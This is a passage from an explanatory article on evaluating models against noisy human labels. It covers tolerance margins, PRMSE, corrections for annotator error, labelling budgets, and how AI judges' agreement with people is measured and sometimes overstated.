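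People looking at finished boxes are much less demanding than people drawing them. Russakovsky, Li and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Best of Both Worlds*, reported that it was surprisingly hard to train people to tell an overlap of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye. PASCAL's margin may be strict enough for a user who only needs to see roughly where a dog is, but a robot that has to grasp a cup needs a tighter one.

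### Margins fitted to human variation

COCO's test for body joints takes its margins from measured disagreement. Models must mark 17 points on each person, such as the eyes, shoulders and hips. The organisers had people label the same points more than once in 5,000 images and measured how much the positions varied, relative to the size of the person. The typical deviation, σ, was about 0.025 for eyes and 0.107 for hips, since a hip under clothing has no visible centre. The similarity between a model's point and the reference is then

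$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2s^2(2\sigma)^2}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance between them and *s* is the square root of the person's area in the image. For a person who covers 10,000 pixels, *s* is 100, and a mistake of 10 pixels gives a similarity of 0.14 on an eye and 0.90 on a hip. The measure also has no hard edge, because credit falls smoothly with distance.

COCO then averages the similarity over a person's visible points and applies the same ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. If annotators' errors are normally distributed both horizontally and vertically, a second annotator's labels would have an average similarity of about 0.89. The labels for a typical person would therefore fail the two strictest thresholds, 0.90 and 0.95, so the score would still count as error some of the annotation noise that the formula was designed to absorb.

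Doctors who plan radiotherapy outline healthy organs on a scan so that the beam can avoid them. Researchers usually compare outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. The same error lowers the score more on small organs. If the outline of a spherical organ is 1 mm too large in every direction, the Dice score is 0.97 for a radius of 50 mm and 0.73 for a radius of 5 mm.

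Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues (2021), in *Clinically Applicable Segmentation of Head and Neck Anatomy for Radiotherapy*, instead proposed surface Dice, the share of the two outlines' surfaces that lies within a set distance τ of the other outline. The oversized outlines above both score 1 if τ is 1 mm or more. They set τ separately for each organ, at the 95th percentile of the distances between different specialists' outlines of the same scans. τ was about 1 mm for the jawbone, whose edge is sharp on a scan, and almost 3 mm for the parotid gland, a salivary gland with a blurred edge.

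The parts of the surface outside this margin are roughly the parts that a doctor would have to redraw. Vaassen, Hazelaar and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Measures for Assessing Time-Saving of Automatic Organ-at-Risk Segmentation in Radiotherapy*, found that surface Dice predicted the time saved by automatic outlines better than the ordinary Dice score.

Like other tolerance bands, surface Dice ignores how far outside the margin an error lies, so researchers often also report the largest distance between the outlines. It can also hide a constant bias, such as an outline 2 mm too small that would expose a thin layer of the parotid gland to radiation. The τ values came from only seven scans, so they are rough estimates of how much specialists differ.

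### The quarter-second collar in speech

Speaker diarization is the task of working out who spoke when in a recording. The usual measure is the diarization error rate:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{missed speech}+\text{false speech}+\text{speech given to the wrong speaker}}{\text{total speech in the reference labels}}$$

all measured in seconds. In the evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in the 2000s, the scorer ignored the 250 milliseconds on each side of every boundary in the reference labels. NIST gave two reasons for this "forgiveness collar". Annotators mark boundaries inconsistently, and it is debatable when a word that begins with a sound like "p" starts, because the speaker's lips close silently before any sound comes out.

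A collar removes a fixed amount of time from each turn, so it affects short turns most:

| Length of turn | Speech left out of the score |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5% |
| 2 seconds | 25% |
| 1 second | 50% |
| 0.5 seconds or less | 100% |

A conversation with 50 turns of 10 seconds and 200 replies of half a second, such as "yes" or "mm-hm", has 600 seconds of speech. A system that gets every long turn right and misses every reply has an error rate of 100/600, or 16.7%, without the collar and zero with it.

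The DIHARD challenge, which began in 2018, focused on recordings that existing systems handled badly, such as conversations in restaurants, clinical interviews and recordings of small children at home. Its organisers dropped the collar and scored overlapping speech, which many earlier evaluations had left out. Short replies and interruptions are common in such recordings, so a collar would have hidden many of the errors the challenge was meant to reveal. The organisers also told annotators to place boundaries within 10 milliseconds of the true start or end of speech, which reduced the labelling error that a collar is meant to allow for.

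Without a collar, any remaining error in the reference boundaries counts against every system. If the reference boundaries are off by 50 milliseconds on average and a typical turn lasts three seconds, a perfect system would have an error rate of about 3.3%, because each turn has two boundaries. This matters little when systems have error rates of 20%, as they often did on DIHARD, but a great deal at 5%. Other competitions, including the VoxCeleb speaker challenge, kept the 250-millisecond collar, so their error rates can't be compared with those scored without one.

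### Sounds around the house

In the DCASE challenge, a yearly competition in sound recognition, systems had to mark when household sounds such as a dog's bark or a running vacuum cleaner began and ended. A detection counted if its start was within 200 milliseconds of the label and its end was within 200 milliseconds or 20% of the event's length, whichever was larger. Researchers who detect household sounds have since replaced this margin, called a collar, with a different kind.

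Bilen, Ferroni and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for the Robust Evaluation of Sound Event Detection*, argued that such collars make scores depend too heavily on how annotators happen to place boundaries. They proposed measuring how much of the event and the detection overlap. The two rules can give opposite verdicts:

| Event | Detection | 200 ms collar | 70% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner, 10 seconds | Starts 0.3 seconds late, ends on time | Fails | Passes |
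| Dog's bark, 0.3 seconds | Starts 0.15 seconds late, ends on time | Passes | Fails |

The detections cover 97% of the vacuum cleaner's sound but only half of the bark. Scoring by overlap also works better when a detector splits one long sound into several pieces, because the pieces can count together.

From 2021, the household-sound task in DCASE scored every system in two ways. The first score is for uses such as alarms, where the system must react quickly, and requires an overlap of 70%. The second is for uses where timing hardly matters but confusing one sound with another does, so it requires an overlap of only 10% and penalizes confusions. Systems can rank differently on the two scores, and a buyer can pick the one that matches the purpose.

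### Measured disagreement, users' needs or convention

The 5% chart rule and the 250-millisecond collar have lasted because a conventional margin makes results comparable. The main weakness of such margins is that people keep using them for things they were not designed for, such as the 5% rule for years and the collar for half-second replies. The chart benchmarks could correct their rule easily because the answers were already stored. Rescoring those answers under both the old and the corrected rule would have shown how much of the published progress depended on the old one.

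Measuring how much labelers disagree gives a margin that suits each item. The margin can be narrow for an eye and wide for a hip, while one fixed distance would be wrong for both. However, this method requires several people to label the same items, and it misses any error they share. Readers also can't tell from the amount of disagreement whether an error is harmless.

The right margin depends only on the intended use, which sometimes requires more precision than the labels have. Suppose a treatment can tolerate outlines that are 1 mm off, but specialists' outlines of the organ differ by up to 3 mm at 95% of points. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, each specialist's error has a standard deviation of about 1.1 mm. A perfect outline would then be within 1 mm of a single specialist's at only 64% of points. With a 3 mm margin, the perfect outline would pass almost everywhere,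 but outlines that could harm the patient would pass too. Averaging three specialists' outlines raises the perfect outline's score to 89% while keeping the margin at 1 mm.

Chart benchmarks can often take their reference answers from the data used to draw the chart rather than from someone's reading of it. The labels then contain no reading error, so the size of the margin depends only on how precise an answer the user needs.

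## How else can a score be corrected for noisy labels?

A tolerance band changes which answers count as correct. Researchers can also buy more labels, weight errors by their size, or estimate the noise and adjust the score for it. Or they can measure how many people would agree with the model, instead of checking whether it matches one label.

### One label on many items, or several on fewer

Panel labels are more reliable than one person's, so many teams pay for three or five labels per item. To find the better of two models, though, it is usually better to spend the money on more items. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, for models that answer yes-or-no questions, labeling as many items as possible once each gives the best chance of picking the better model when the budget is large enough.

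Random label errors shrink the measured difference between two models, and using the majority label from a panel of annotators restores part of it. If each annotator is right on 80% of items, a single label preserves 0.60 of the true difference and a majority of three preserves 0.79. Because the larger difference is easier to detect, the test needs about 43% fewer items. But each item costs three times as much to label, so the number of items would have to fall by 67% to break even. The reduction never exceeds 56%, however accurate the annotators are.

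Suppose a team can afford 3,000 labels, the better model alone is right on 8% of items and the weaker model alone on 3%:

| Design | Expected lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 items, one label each | 90 items | 18 items | 5.0 |
| 1,000 items, three labels each | 40 items | 10 items | 3.8 |

Dorner and Hardt's proof covers large budgets. For small ones, they checked more than four billion combinations of settings by computer. The result can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse model, or if majority voting mainly improves the labels that help the better one. It also fails when items are expensive to obtain, as with X-rays of a rare disease. In the example above, collecting three labels per item is cheaper once finding an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it once.

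*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise reports that studies that rated each document once gave more stable rankings than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

Single labels are enough to rank models, but they leave the scores too low by an unknown amount. Most of the corrections below therefore need a second label on at least some items.

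### Measures that weigh errors by their size

On an ordered scale, the simplest alternative to exact match is mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's answer and the label. In the disease-severity example from the section on exact match, Model A led Model B by ten points. If their larger misses count as two steps, Model A has the higher mean absolute error, 0.75 against 0.57. Label noise still counts against both models. If annotators' errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, even a perfect model has a mean absolute error of about 0.56.

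Essay-scoring researchers more often use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises each error by the square of its size and corrects for chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of essays that the human scored *i* and the model scored *j*. $E_{ij}$ is the share that would fall there if the two sets of scores kept their own distributions but had nothing to do with each other. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Take five essays that a reader scored 1 to 5:

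| | Scores | Exact match | Mean absolute error | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | | | |
| Model P | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| Model Q | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.75 |

P makes two one-point errors and Q makes one two-point error, so their mean absolute errors are equal. Q scores higher on exact match, and P scores higher on QWK.

QWK has several known faults. Its denominator depends on how widely the scores vary, so the same errors produce a lower value when the essays are of similar quality. Noise in the readers' scores also limits it. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that QWK is highest when the model's scores have the same average and spread as the readers' scores. The readers' errors make their scores vary more than the quality of the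 essays does, so a developer who tunes a model for QWK makes its scores too extreme.

For example, suppose the readers' reliability is 0.5. A model that gives every essay exactly the score it deserves has a QWK of 0.67. Stretching its scores to match the readers' spread raises the QWK to 0.71, but an essay that deserves one point above average now gets 1.41 points above. Testing programmes commonly require a QWK of at least 0.70, so the perfect model would pass only after its scores were distorted.

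### Estimating the error against the true score

Educational researchers have a measure that avoids this problem by estimating how well a model predicts the true score instead of the observed one. It is called the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. As in the formula for ratings, a human score is a true score (the average over all possible readers) plus one reader's error, with variance σ²:

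$$H = T + E$$

If the errors average zero and are unrelated to both the true scores and the model's scores *M*, the squared differences and the variances each split into two parts:

$$\text{MSE}(M,H) = \text{MSE}(M,T) + \sigma^2 \qquad\quad \text{Var}(H) = \text{Var}(T) + \sigma^2$$

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference. Nobody can observe *T*, but subtracting σ² from the observed quantities gives the ones that involve it:

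$$\text{PRMSE} = 1-\frac{\text{MSE}(M,T)}{\text{Var}(T)} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(M,H)-\sigma^2}{\text{Var}(H)-\sigma^2}$$

A perfect model has a PRMSE of 1, and a model that gives every essay the average score has 0.

As with repeated film ratings, σ² is half the average squared difference between two scores for the same essay. Suppose that average is 0.6, so σ² is 0.3. If the readers' scores have a variance of 1.0 and the model's mean squared error against them is 0.44, then

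$$\text{PRMSE} = 1-\frac{0.44-0.30}{1.00-0.30} = 0.80$$

Without the correction, the model would appear to explain 56% of the variance (its R²). Dividing R² by the readers' reliability, here 0.70, also gives the PRMSE.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, tested PRMSE by simulation. They generated true scores for 10,000 essays on a scale from 1 to 6, then added random errors to create 200 readers in four groups. Two readers from the least consistent group correlated at about 0.40, and two from the most consistent at about 0.80. They then compared one fixed set of machine scores with the average scores of different pairs of readers. The R² of the machine scores against the true scores was 0.80.

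| Measure | Range across pairs of readers |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| R² | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| PRMSE | 0.76 to 0.82 |

The machine scores never changed, so all the variation came from the readers. Testing programmes often try to allow for differences between readers by subtracting the correlation between machine and reader from the correlation between two readers. That difference also varied, from −0.05 to −0.30.

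In a second test, Loukina and colleagues scored 25 systems of known quality, each against a different pair of readers, as happens when separate studies use separate data. The usual measures identified the worst systems but mixed up the others. Ranking by the difference between the two correlations put some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones. PRMSE put the quality groups in the right order, but it was likely to succeed because the researchers had generated the readers' errors almost exactly as PRMSE assumes.

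Averaging more readers' scores also brings the usual measures close to their true values, but Loukina and colleagues needed at least ten extra ratings per essay for stable results. PRMSE requires only that a random subset of essays have two scores each, and the number of essays in that subset matters, not its share of the whole. They recommend at least 1,000 double-scored essays, or perhaps 500 if the readers' scores correlate above 0.65. With 1,000, the estimates for one system still varied over a range of 0.24 for the least consistent readers, compared with 0.06 for the most consistent. With only 100, some estimates were around 1.6. The true PRMSE can't exceed 1, so an estimate above 1 means the subset is too small.

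PRMSE also has limits that adding more essays does not fix. If all the readers overvalue long essays, that preference becomes part of the "true" score. If one reader scores every essay, that reader's strictness also becomes part of it, so Loukina and colleagues advise spreading the essays over many readers. They have not tested the measure on data in which some essays are harder to score consistently than others. PRMSE never changes the order of systems scored on the same labels, because it subtracts the same σ² from each one's mean squared error, so it is mainly useful for comparing results across datasets.

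There is no agreed PRMSE above which a scoring program is good enough. Casabianca and colleagues show that a low PRMSE can come from a weak correlation or from scores with the wrong average or spread. For example, if a model's scores are all too high by half a standard deviation of the true scores, its PRMSE falls by 0.25, although its correlation stays the same.

They also mention a test question on which a program had a PRMSE of 0.25 but a QWK of 0.86 and an average score close to the readers'. The PRMSE and QWK can't both come from the same set of scores, because PRMSE is at least as high as R², and a QWK of 0.86 with matching averages requires an R² of at least 0.43. They may come from different samples, or from scores before and after rounding.

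### Inverting known error rates

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the observed-accuracy formula can run backwards. Let *r* be the share of a model's answers that annotators mark correct. With *s* and α again standing for the shares of correct and wrong answers they accept, the model's true accuracy is

$$\theta = \frac{r-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

Take the lenient checker from the section on ceilings, who accepted 98% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The model's score was 70.8%, and the formula recovers its true accuracy:

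$$\theta = \frac{0.708-0.30}{0.98-0.30} = 0.60$$

The correction makes the result less precise. Suppose the checker marks 1,000 answers, and an expert has separately reviewed 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to measure *s* and α. The raw score of 70.8% has a margin of error of about ±3 points, while the corrected score of 60% has a margin of about ±7. The margin grows because dividing by *s* − α magnifies the sampling error, and because *s* and α are estimates with sampling errors of their own. As Choi and colleagues point out, checking more answers doesn't remove the uncertainty in those two rates. In this example, the margin would still be about ±6 points even with unlimited answers.

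If the expert had instead judged a random 200 of the model's answers, the margin would also have been about ±7 points, without a checker or correction. Inverting error rates therefore saves money mainly when a team can reuse rates measured earlier, perhaps on another model's answers. But reused rates can be badly wrong for a new model.

The reason is that α depends on which wrong answers the model gives. Foody's simulated classifier was right on 80% of cases, with reference labels that were right on 90%. Someone who knew only the labels' accuracy would set *s* to 0.9 and α to 0.1. The result depends on where the label errors fall:

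| Label errors | Measured accuracy | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier's errors | 74% | 80% |
| All on cases the classifier gets wrong | 90% | 100% |
| All on cases the classifier gets right | 70% | 75% |

When the classifier shares the annotators' errors, the correction makes it look perfect. The labels actually accept all of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones, so *s* is 1 and α is 0.5. With those values the formula gives the right answer:

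$$\theta = \frac{0.90-0.50}{1-0.50} = 0.80$$

To find them, someone would have to check this classifier's answers against a source that does not share the annotators' mistakes. This check matters most for models trained on the same annotators' labels.

### Scoring by level of agreement

Another option is to report uncorrected scores separately for items on which the panel was unanimous, nearly unanimous or split. With chest X-rays, this revealed a gap between radiologists and AI models that split votes had partly hidden. The method needs several labels per item and works best with a human baseline for each group, because a model's score of 62% on split items, for example, is hard to interpret without people's score on the same items.

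The groups are only a rough guide to how contested an item is. If 75% of all annotators would choose the same label for an item, a panel of five will still be unanimous about 24% of the time. Small groups can also give unstable scores, as happened with the X-rays of enlarged hearts.

Some researchers remove contested items from the test. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that such items still come up when the model is used, and that removing them hides views its users hold. Reporting a separate score for each group keeps these items in the test.

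### Separating opinions from slips

For tasks such as spotting toxic comments, Gordon and colleagues instead measure what share of people would agree with the model's decision, because a platform has to either remove a comment or keep it. If 70% of annotators call a comment toxic and the model does too, the model matches the panel label, but about 30% of people would object.

Some of that 30% may be slips. Gordon and colleagues therefore try to estimate each annotator's "primary label", the label they would give most often if they labelled the item many times without remembering their earlier answers. Their method has four steps.

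It starts with self-agreement. Suppose an annotator departs from their primary label with probability *p*. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from the same person match if both are primary labels or both are slips, so the two answers differ with probability

$$d = 1-\left[(1-p)^2+p^2\right] = 2p-2p^2$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

If annotators change their answer 18% of the time when they see an item again, *p* is 10%.

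The next step removes the slips from the observed votes. If a share $v$ of annotators chose a label, the estimated share whose primary label it is comes to

$$v^* = \frac{v-p}{1-2p}$$

Slips tend to make a split look more even than people's opinions are, so the correction moves it towards the majority. With a slip rate *p* of 10%, a 70–30 split becomes 75–25. If the minority share is below *p*, the method sets it to zero and treats the item as having one agreed answer. A version of the formula for more than two labels assumes that slips spread evenly over the other labels.

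The researcher then draws at least ten labels per item from the corrected shares and scores the model's single answer against all of them with any standard measure.

Few datasets contain enough repeated labels to estimate *p* for each person and item. Gordon and colleagues instead pool items with similar levels of disagreement and estimate one rate for each group. For datasets with no repeats at all, they predict each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators and treat the prediction errors as slips. On a large set of toxicity labels from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online safety, the three available estimates of the average slip rate were quite different:

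| How the slip rate is estimated | Average slip rate | A 70–30 split becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated labels | 12.2% | 76–24 |
| Prediction errors on the labels used for fitting | 16.3% | 80–20 |
| Prediction errors on new labels | 22.2% | 86–14 |

The last column applies each average rate to a single item. Gordon and colleagues chose the middle method for datasets without repeats because its result was closer to the rate from repeated labels. That method still overstates slips here, which would make people seem to agree more than they do.

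In Gordon and colleagues' best-known result, AUC (a measure of ranking) on the Jigsaw toxicity task falls from 0.95 to 0.73 after the correction, but the two scores are for different classifiers. Real models had a reported score of 0.95 against panel labels, while 0.73 is the corrected score of a hypothetical "oracle" that always gives the majority label. The oracle would score 1 against panel labels. Gordon and colleagues describe its corrected score as the highest that any classifier could reach.

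That goes too far for AUC. The oracle gives only yes-or-no answers, while a model can rank comments by the share of people who would find them toxic. Suppose a test has four equal groups of comments, which 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% of people find toxic. Against individual opinions, giving each comment its majority label gets an AUC of 0.75, and ranking the comments by those percentages gets about 0.83. The drop from 0.95 to 0.73 therefore combines two changes, from panel labels to individual opinions and from graded scores to yes-or-no answers.

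The correction made little difference on ordinary tasks such as recognising objects, where people mostly agree. On toxicity, much of the disagreement remains after the correction, so a platform can expect many users to object even to the best possible decisions.

The method depends on self-agreement being a good sign of a real opinion. Someone who misreads the instructions the same way every time, or clicks the same button on every comment, has perfect self-agreement, so the method counts their labels as opinions. People who remember their first answer also look more consistent than they are. If the annotators are not typical of the platform's users, the result is the share of annotators who would agree with the model, not the share of users.

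### Scoring a model on the whole spread of answers

Other researchers have the model predict how people's answers will divide, then score that prediction. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, a model that predicts 60% gets a full score, and one that is certain the comment is toxic loses credit. Majority-vote accuracy would count both as right. The disagreement deconvolution would also score them the same, because both models make the same decision and the same share of people would disagree with it.

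The right choice depends on what the model is for. Predicting the spread is useful if a platform wants to send contested comments to a person, or if a researcher wants to forecast opinion. Gordon and colleagues argue that if the platform only removes or keeps each comment, a model can predict the spread perfectly and still make decisions that many users reject. They also point out that the raw spread includes people's mistakes, so a model can score higher by predicting them.

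A common measure is total variation. For each item it adds up the gaps between the predicted and observed shares of every label:

$$\text{TV} = \sum_y \left|P_{\text{model}}(y)-P_{\text{people}}(y)\right|$$

For the comment above, the model that predicts 60% scores 0, and the one that is certain scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Some definitions halve this sum. Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, divides the share of people who chose each label by the model's predicted probability for it, takes the logarithm, multiplies it by the share, and adds up the results for all labels. It becomes infinite if anyone chooses a label that the model gave zero probability, so a single careless annotator can do this to the score of a model that is certain.

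Both measures need many labels per item, because a few labels give a poor picture of how opinion divides. These are the expected total variation scores on the same comment, where lower is better:

| Labels per item | Model predicts 60% toxic | Model is certain it is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

With one label per item, the model that is certain beats the one that knows exactly how people will divide.

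The best use of a labelling budget therefore changes with the measure. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated annotators whose answers varied roughly as in five real datasets. They compared a model that answered like the annotators with one whose answers contained added noise, and looked for the smallest budget that could tell the two apart. These are the results for four of the datasets:

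| Dataset | Majority-vote accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensive posts, 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |
| Tweets about changes of job | 500 labels, 100 per item | 250 labels, 240 per item |

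For accuracy, one or two labels per item worked best on four of the five datasets, which broadly fits Dorner and Hardt's theorem. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), which summarizes this research for a wider audience, calls the usual one to five labels per item "often insufficient". That is right for measures of the whole spread of labels but misleading for majority-vote accuracy.

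The designs for total variation are not practical. With 120 labels per item, 1,000 labels cover only eight comments, and with 240 per item, 250 labels cover a single tweet. So few items were enough in the simulation because the researchers added noise to the worse model's answers in the same proportion on every item. Real models often fail on particular kinds of comment, which a test with eight comments would probably miss. The simulated models also answered each item as many times as there were annotators, so part of the gain came from extra model answers rather than extra human labels. Pandita and colleagues say they have not checked the results with newly collected labels.

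Ratings on a numerical scale show a similar pattern. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that comparing models by mean absolute error worked better when more of the budget went to ratings per item, up to about 100. Counting the items on which one model came closer than the other worked better when more of the budget went to additional items. With 1,000 items, their simulated models needed at least 25 ratings per item before the difference in mean absolute error was statistically significant, a total of 25,000 labels, which few test sets have.

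Both simulations treat every label as if it came from a different person. In practice, one person labels many items and brings the same habits to all of them, so averaging out an unusually strict annotator takes more people, not more items. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) included these habits in the simulation, the best number of annotators per item for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100 on the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 on the toxic comments. The total budget needed for a significant result also rose.

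## What do these limits mean for AI judges and for models trained on human preferences?

Inconsistent human labels limit the measured accuracy of both AI judges and reward models, because both are tested against human judgements. An AI judge is a language model that grades other models' answers, for example by rating a summary from 1 to 5. Researchers check it by comparing its grades with people's. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person will choose. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and they test the reward model on human choices that were not in its training data.

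### Upper bounds for judges in a 20-task study

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, had 11 language models judge items that people had already judged in 20 datasets, on matters from grammar to recipe quality. Where several people had judged each item, the researchers also estimated an upper bound on the models' scores. They drew one person's answer per item at random, correlated the drawn answers with everyone's combined answers, and averaged the result over 1,000 draws. For categorical judgements, they used Cohen's kappa instead of a correlation.

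The method comes from neuroscience and assumes that no model can match the group better than one of its members does. A model that gives the typical answer can exceed this bound, for the same reason that it can beat human agreement. Bavaresco and colleagues expected some models to exceed their bounds for a different reason, which is that the bounds are estimates and contain errors. On the recipes, GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.78 against a bound of 0.65. On most other datasets, the models stayed well below their bounds.

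The bound can also be too high because, as in Foley's simulation, each drawn answer is part of the average. For three annotators whose individual ratings have reliability *R*, the expected bound is

$$\sqrt{R+\frac{1-R}{3}}$$

Even if all three annotators answered at random (*R* = 0), the bound would be 0.58. Three annotators rated chatbot replies from the Topical Chat dataset with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.08, and the published bound was 0.56. If reliability was about 0.08, a perfect model would reach only about 0.45.

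### Judges and people on the same items

Recent studies often report judge–human agreement alongside human–human agreement, but their scoring rules differ. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided, yes or no, whether chatbot responses broke a given rule. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), experts and a judge scored the structure of proposed laws on a five-level scale. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and two judges chose the better of two research ideas or called a tie.

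| Study | Scoring rule | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Exact match | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Exact match | 64% and 65% | 44% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | No opposite choices | 90% and 93% | 90% |

The two-point gap in the first row could be due to chance, since the human figure comes from 90 comparisons. The scientific-law judge matched the experts' combined score exactly on 66.7% of items and came within one level on 98.5%. The paper argues that exact match understates agreement, and it relies on weighted kappa instead. That is sensible, because someone who always picks a central level can also do well under a within-one rule.

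The last two rows describe the same choices. Under the looser rule, two raters conflict only when they favour opposite ideas. This is like a within-one rule on a three-step scale, so a judge that always called a tie would score 100%. Under exact match, the judges appear to beat people by 20 points, which is more than noise in the human choices can explain. If two people agree on 44% of three-way choices, a model that always gives the most popular answer matches one person at most 60% of the time. The 44% figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 30% to 58%, and is probably too low.

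It is also common to compare a judge's correlation with a panel's average to the correlation between pairs of experts. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that its judge correlated more strongly with the average of 16 experts than pairs of experts correlated with each other. A typical expert would pass that test too. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.30, one expert's ratings correlate at about 0.51 with the average of fifteen others. The paper also reports that its judge was within one point of the experts' average on 57.5% of items and calls this acceptable. However, the experts' scores were close to the top of a five-point scale, so a constant answer of 4 would probably have done better.

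*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) allows a fairer comparison. Three small AI judges rated from 1 to 5 how much of a sentence's meaning survived translation into another language and back. On 300 translations, the judges' average correlated at 0.78 with the average of three professional annotators. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 among the judges and 0.69 among the annotators, though the judges' higher agreement with each other may only reflect shared mistakes. If 0.69 is the reliability of one person's ratings, a fourth person would correlate with the human average at about 0.77, and a second panel of three people at about 0.87. The three judges' average therefore matches the human average about as well as one extra annotator would.

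### Apparent leads on contested items

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the apparent lead of AI judges comes from such mismatched comparisons. It reanalysed three sets of human ratings from software engineering, with three, six and nine raters per item. In one, GPT-4 rated how well programmers' notes explained the reason for a code change. Its alpha with the panel's median rating was 0.75, while the alpha among the human raters was 0.69. But when the researchers held out each person in turn and compared their ratings with the median of the other five, the alpha was 0.78. Over all items in the three sets, the best AI judges from the original studies scored below the held-out person.

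The researchers found that grouping items by how much human raters disagree can also create false leads for an AI judge. Suppose three people rate a summary 1, 3 and 5. The summary counts as contested because they disagree, and the median is 3. A judge that answers 3 matches the median exactly, while the human ratings are far apart because the summary was selected for disagreement. On the most contested summaries of Java code, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out person by 0.43 in alpha.

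To test whether this reflected skill, the study put a person in the judge's place and counted a summary as contested when the other two raters disagreed. The person also appeared to lead, by 0.48. GPT-4-turbo, scored the same way, led by only 0.26, so it was doing worse than a person even though the contested items had made it look superhuman.

The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all still scored significantly below the held-out person on each of the nine overall comparisons. The study reused prompts written for older judges, so better prompts might narrow the gap. Grouping items by rater agreement also inflates the human score where agreement is highest. On items where every rater gave the same score, a held-out rater gets a perfect alpha by construction, but a new person would not.

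### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test requires at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 labelled items.

They leave out one annotator at a time. On each item, they measure how well the model's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and how well the left-out person's label does. Let $\rho_f$ be the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as the person, and $\rho_h$ the share on which the person matches at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that person if a significance test supports

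$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance ε reflects that a model costs less than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests.

For example, suppose that on 100 items the model does at least as well as the person on 78, and the person does at least as well as the model on 84. Although the model is six points behind, it counts as beating the person with an allowance of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.01), but not with an allowance of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.26). Passing therefore means that the model is not much worse than a person, and the same shortfall is more likely to pass when the people are experts.

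With the right prompt, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. Without example answers in the prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations. The experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, and GPT-4o matched their majority 68% of the time. When the remaining annotators disagree among themselves, chance largely decides whether the model or the left-out annotator matches them better, so the test rarely gives a significant result. A model as good as the annotators can therefore fail because the labels are noisy.

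Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for categories, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority label, including the majority's mistakes.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to datasets in which different people labelled different items. It draws three human labels per item and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the model's label replaces one of them. To pass, the model may lower alpha by at most 0.1 × (1 − *R*), where *R* is the alpha for the human labels, after allowing for sampling error. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset with step-by-step prompting, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. On one dataset of photographs with known answers, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

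When people barely agree, even a model that answers at random can pass. Replacing one of three labels with a random one leaves only one pair of raters that agrees above chance, so alpha falls from *R* to about *R*/3. The loss is smaller than the allowance when

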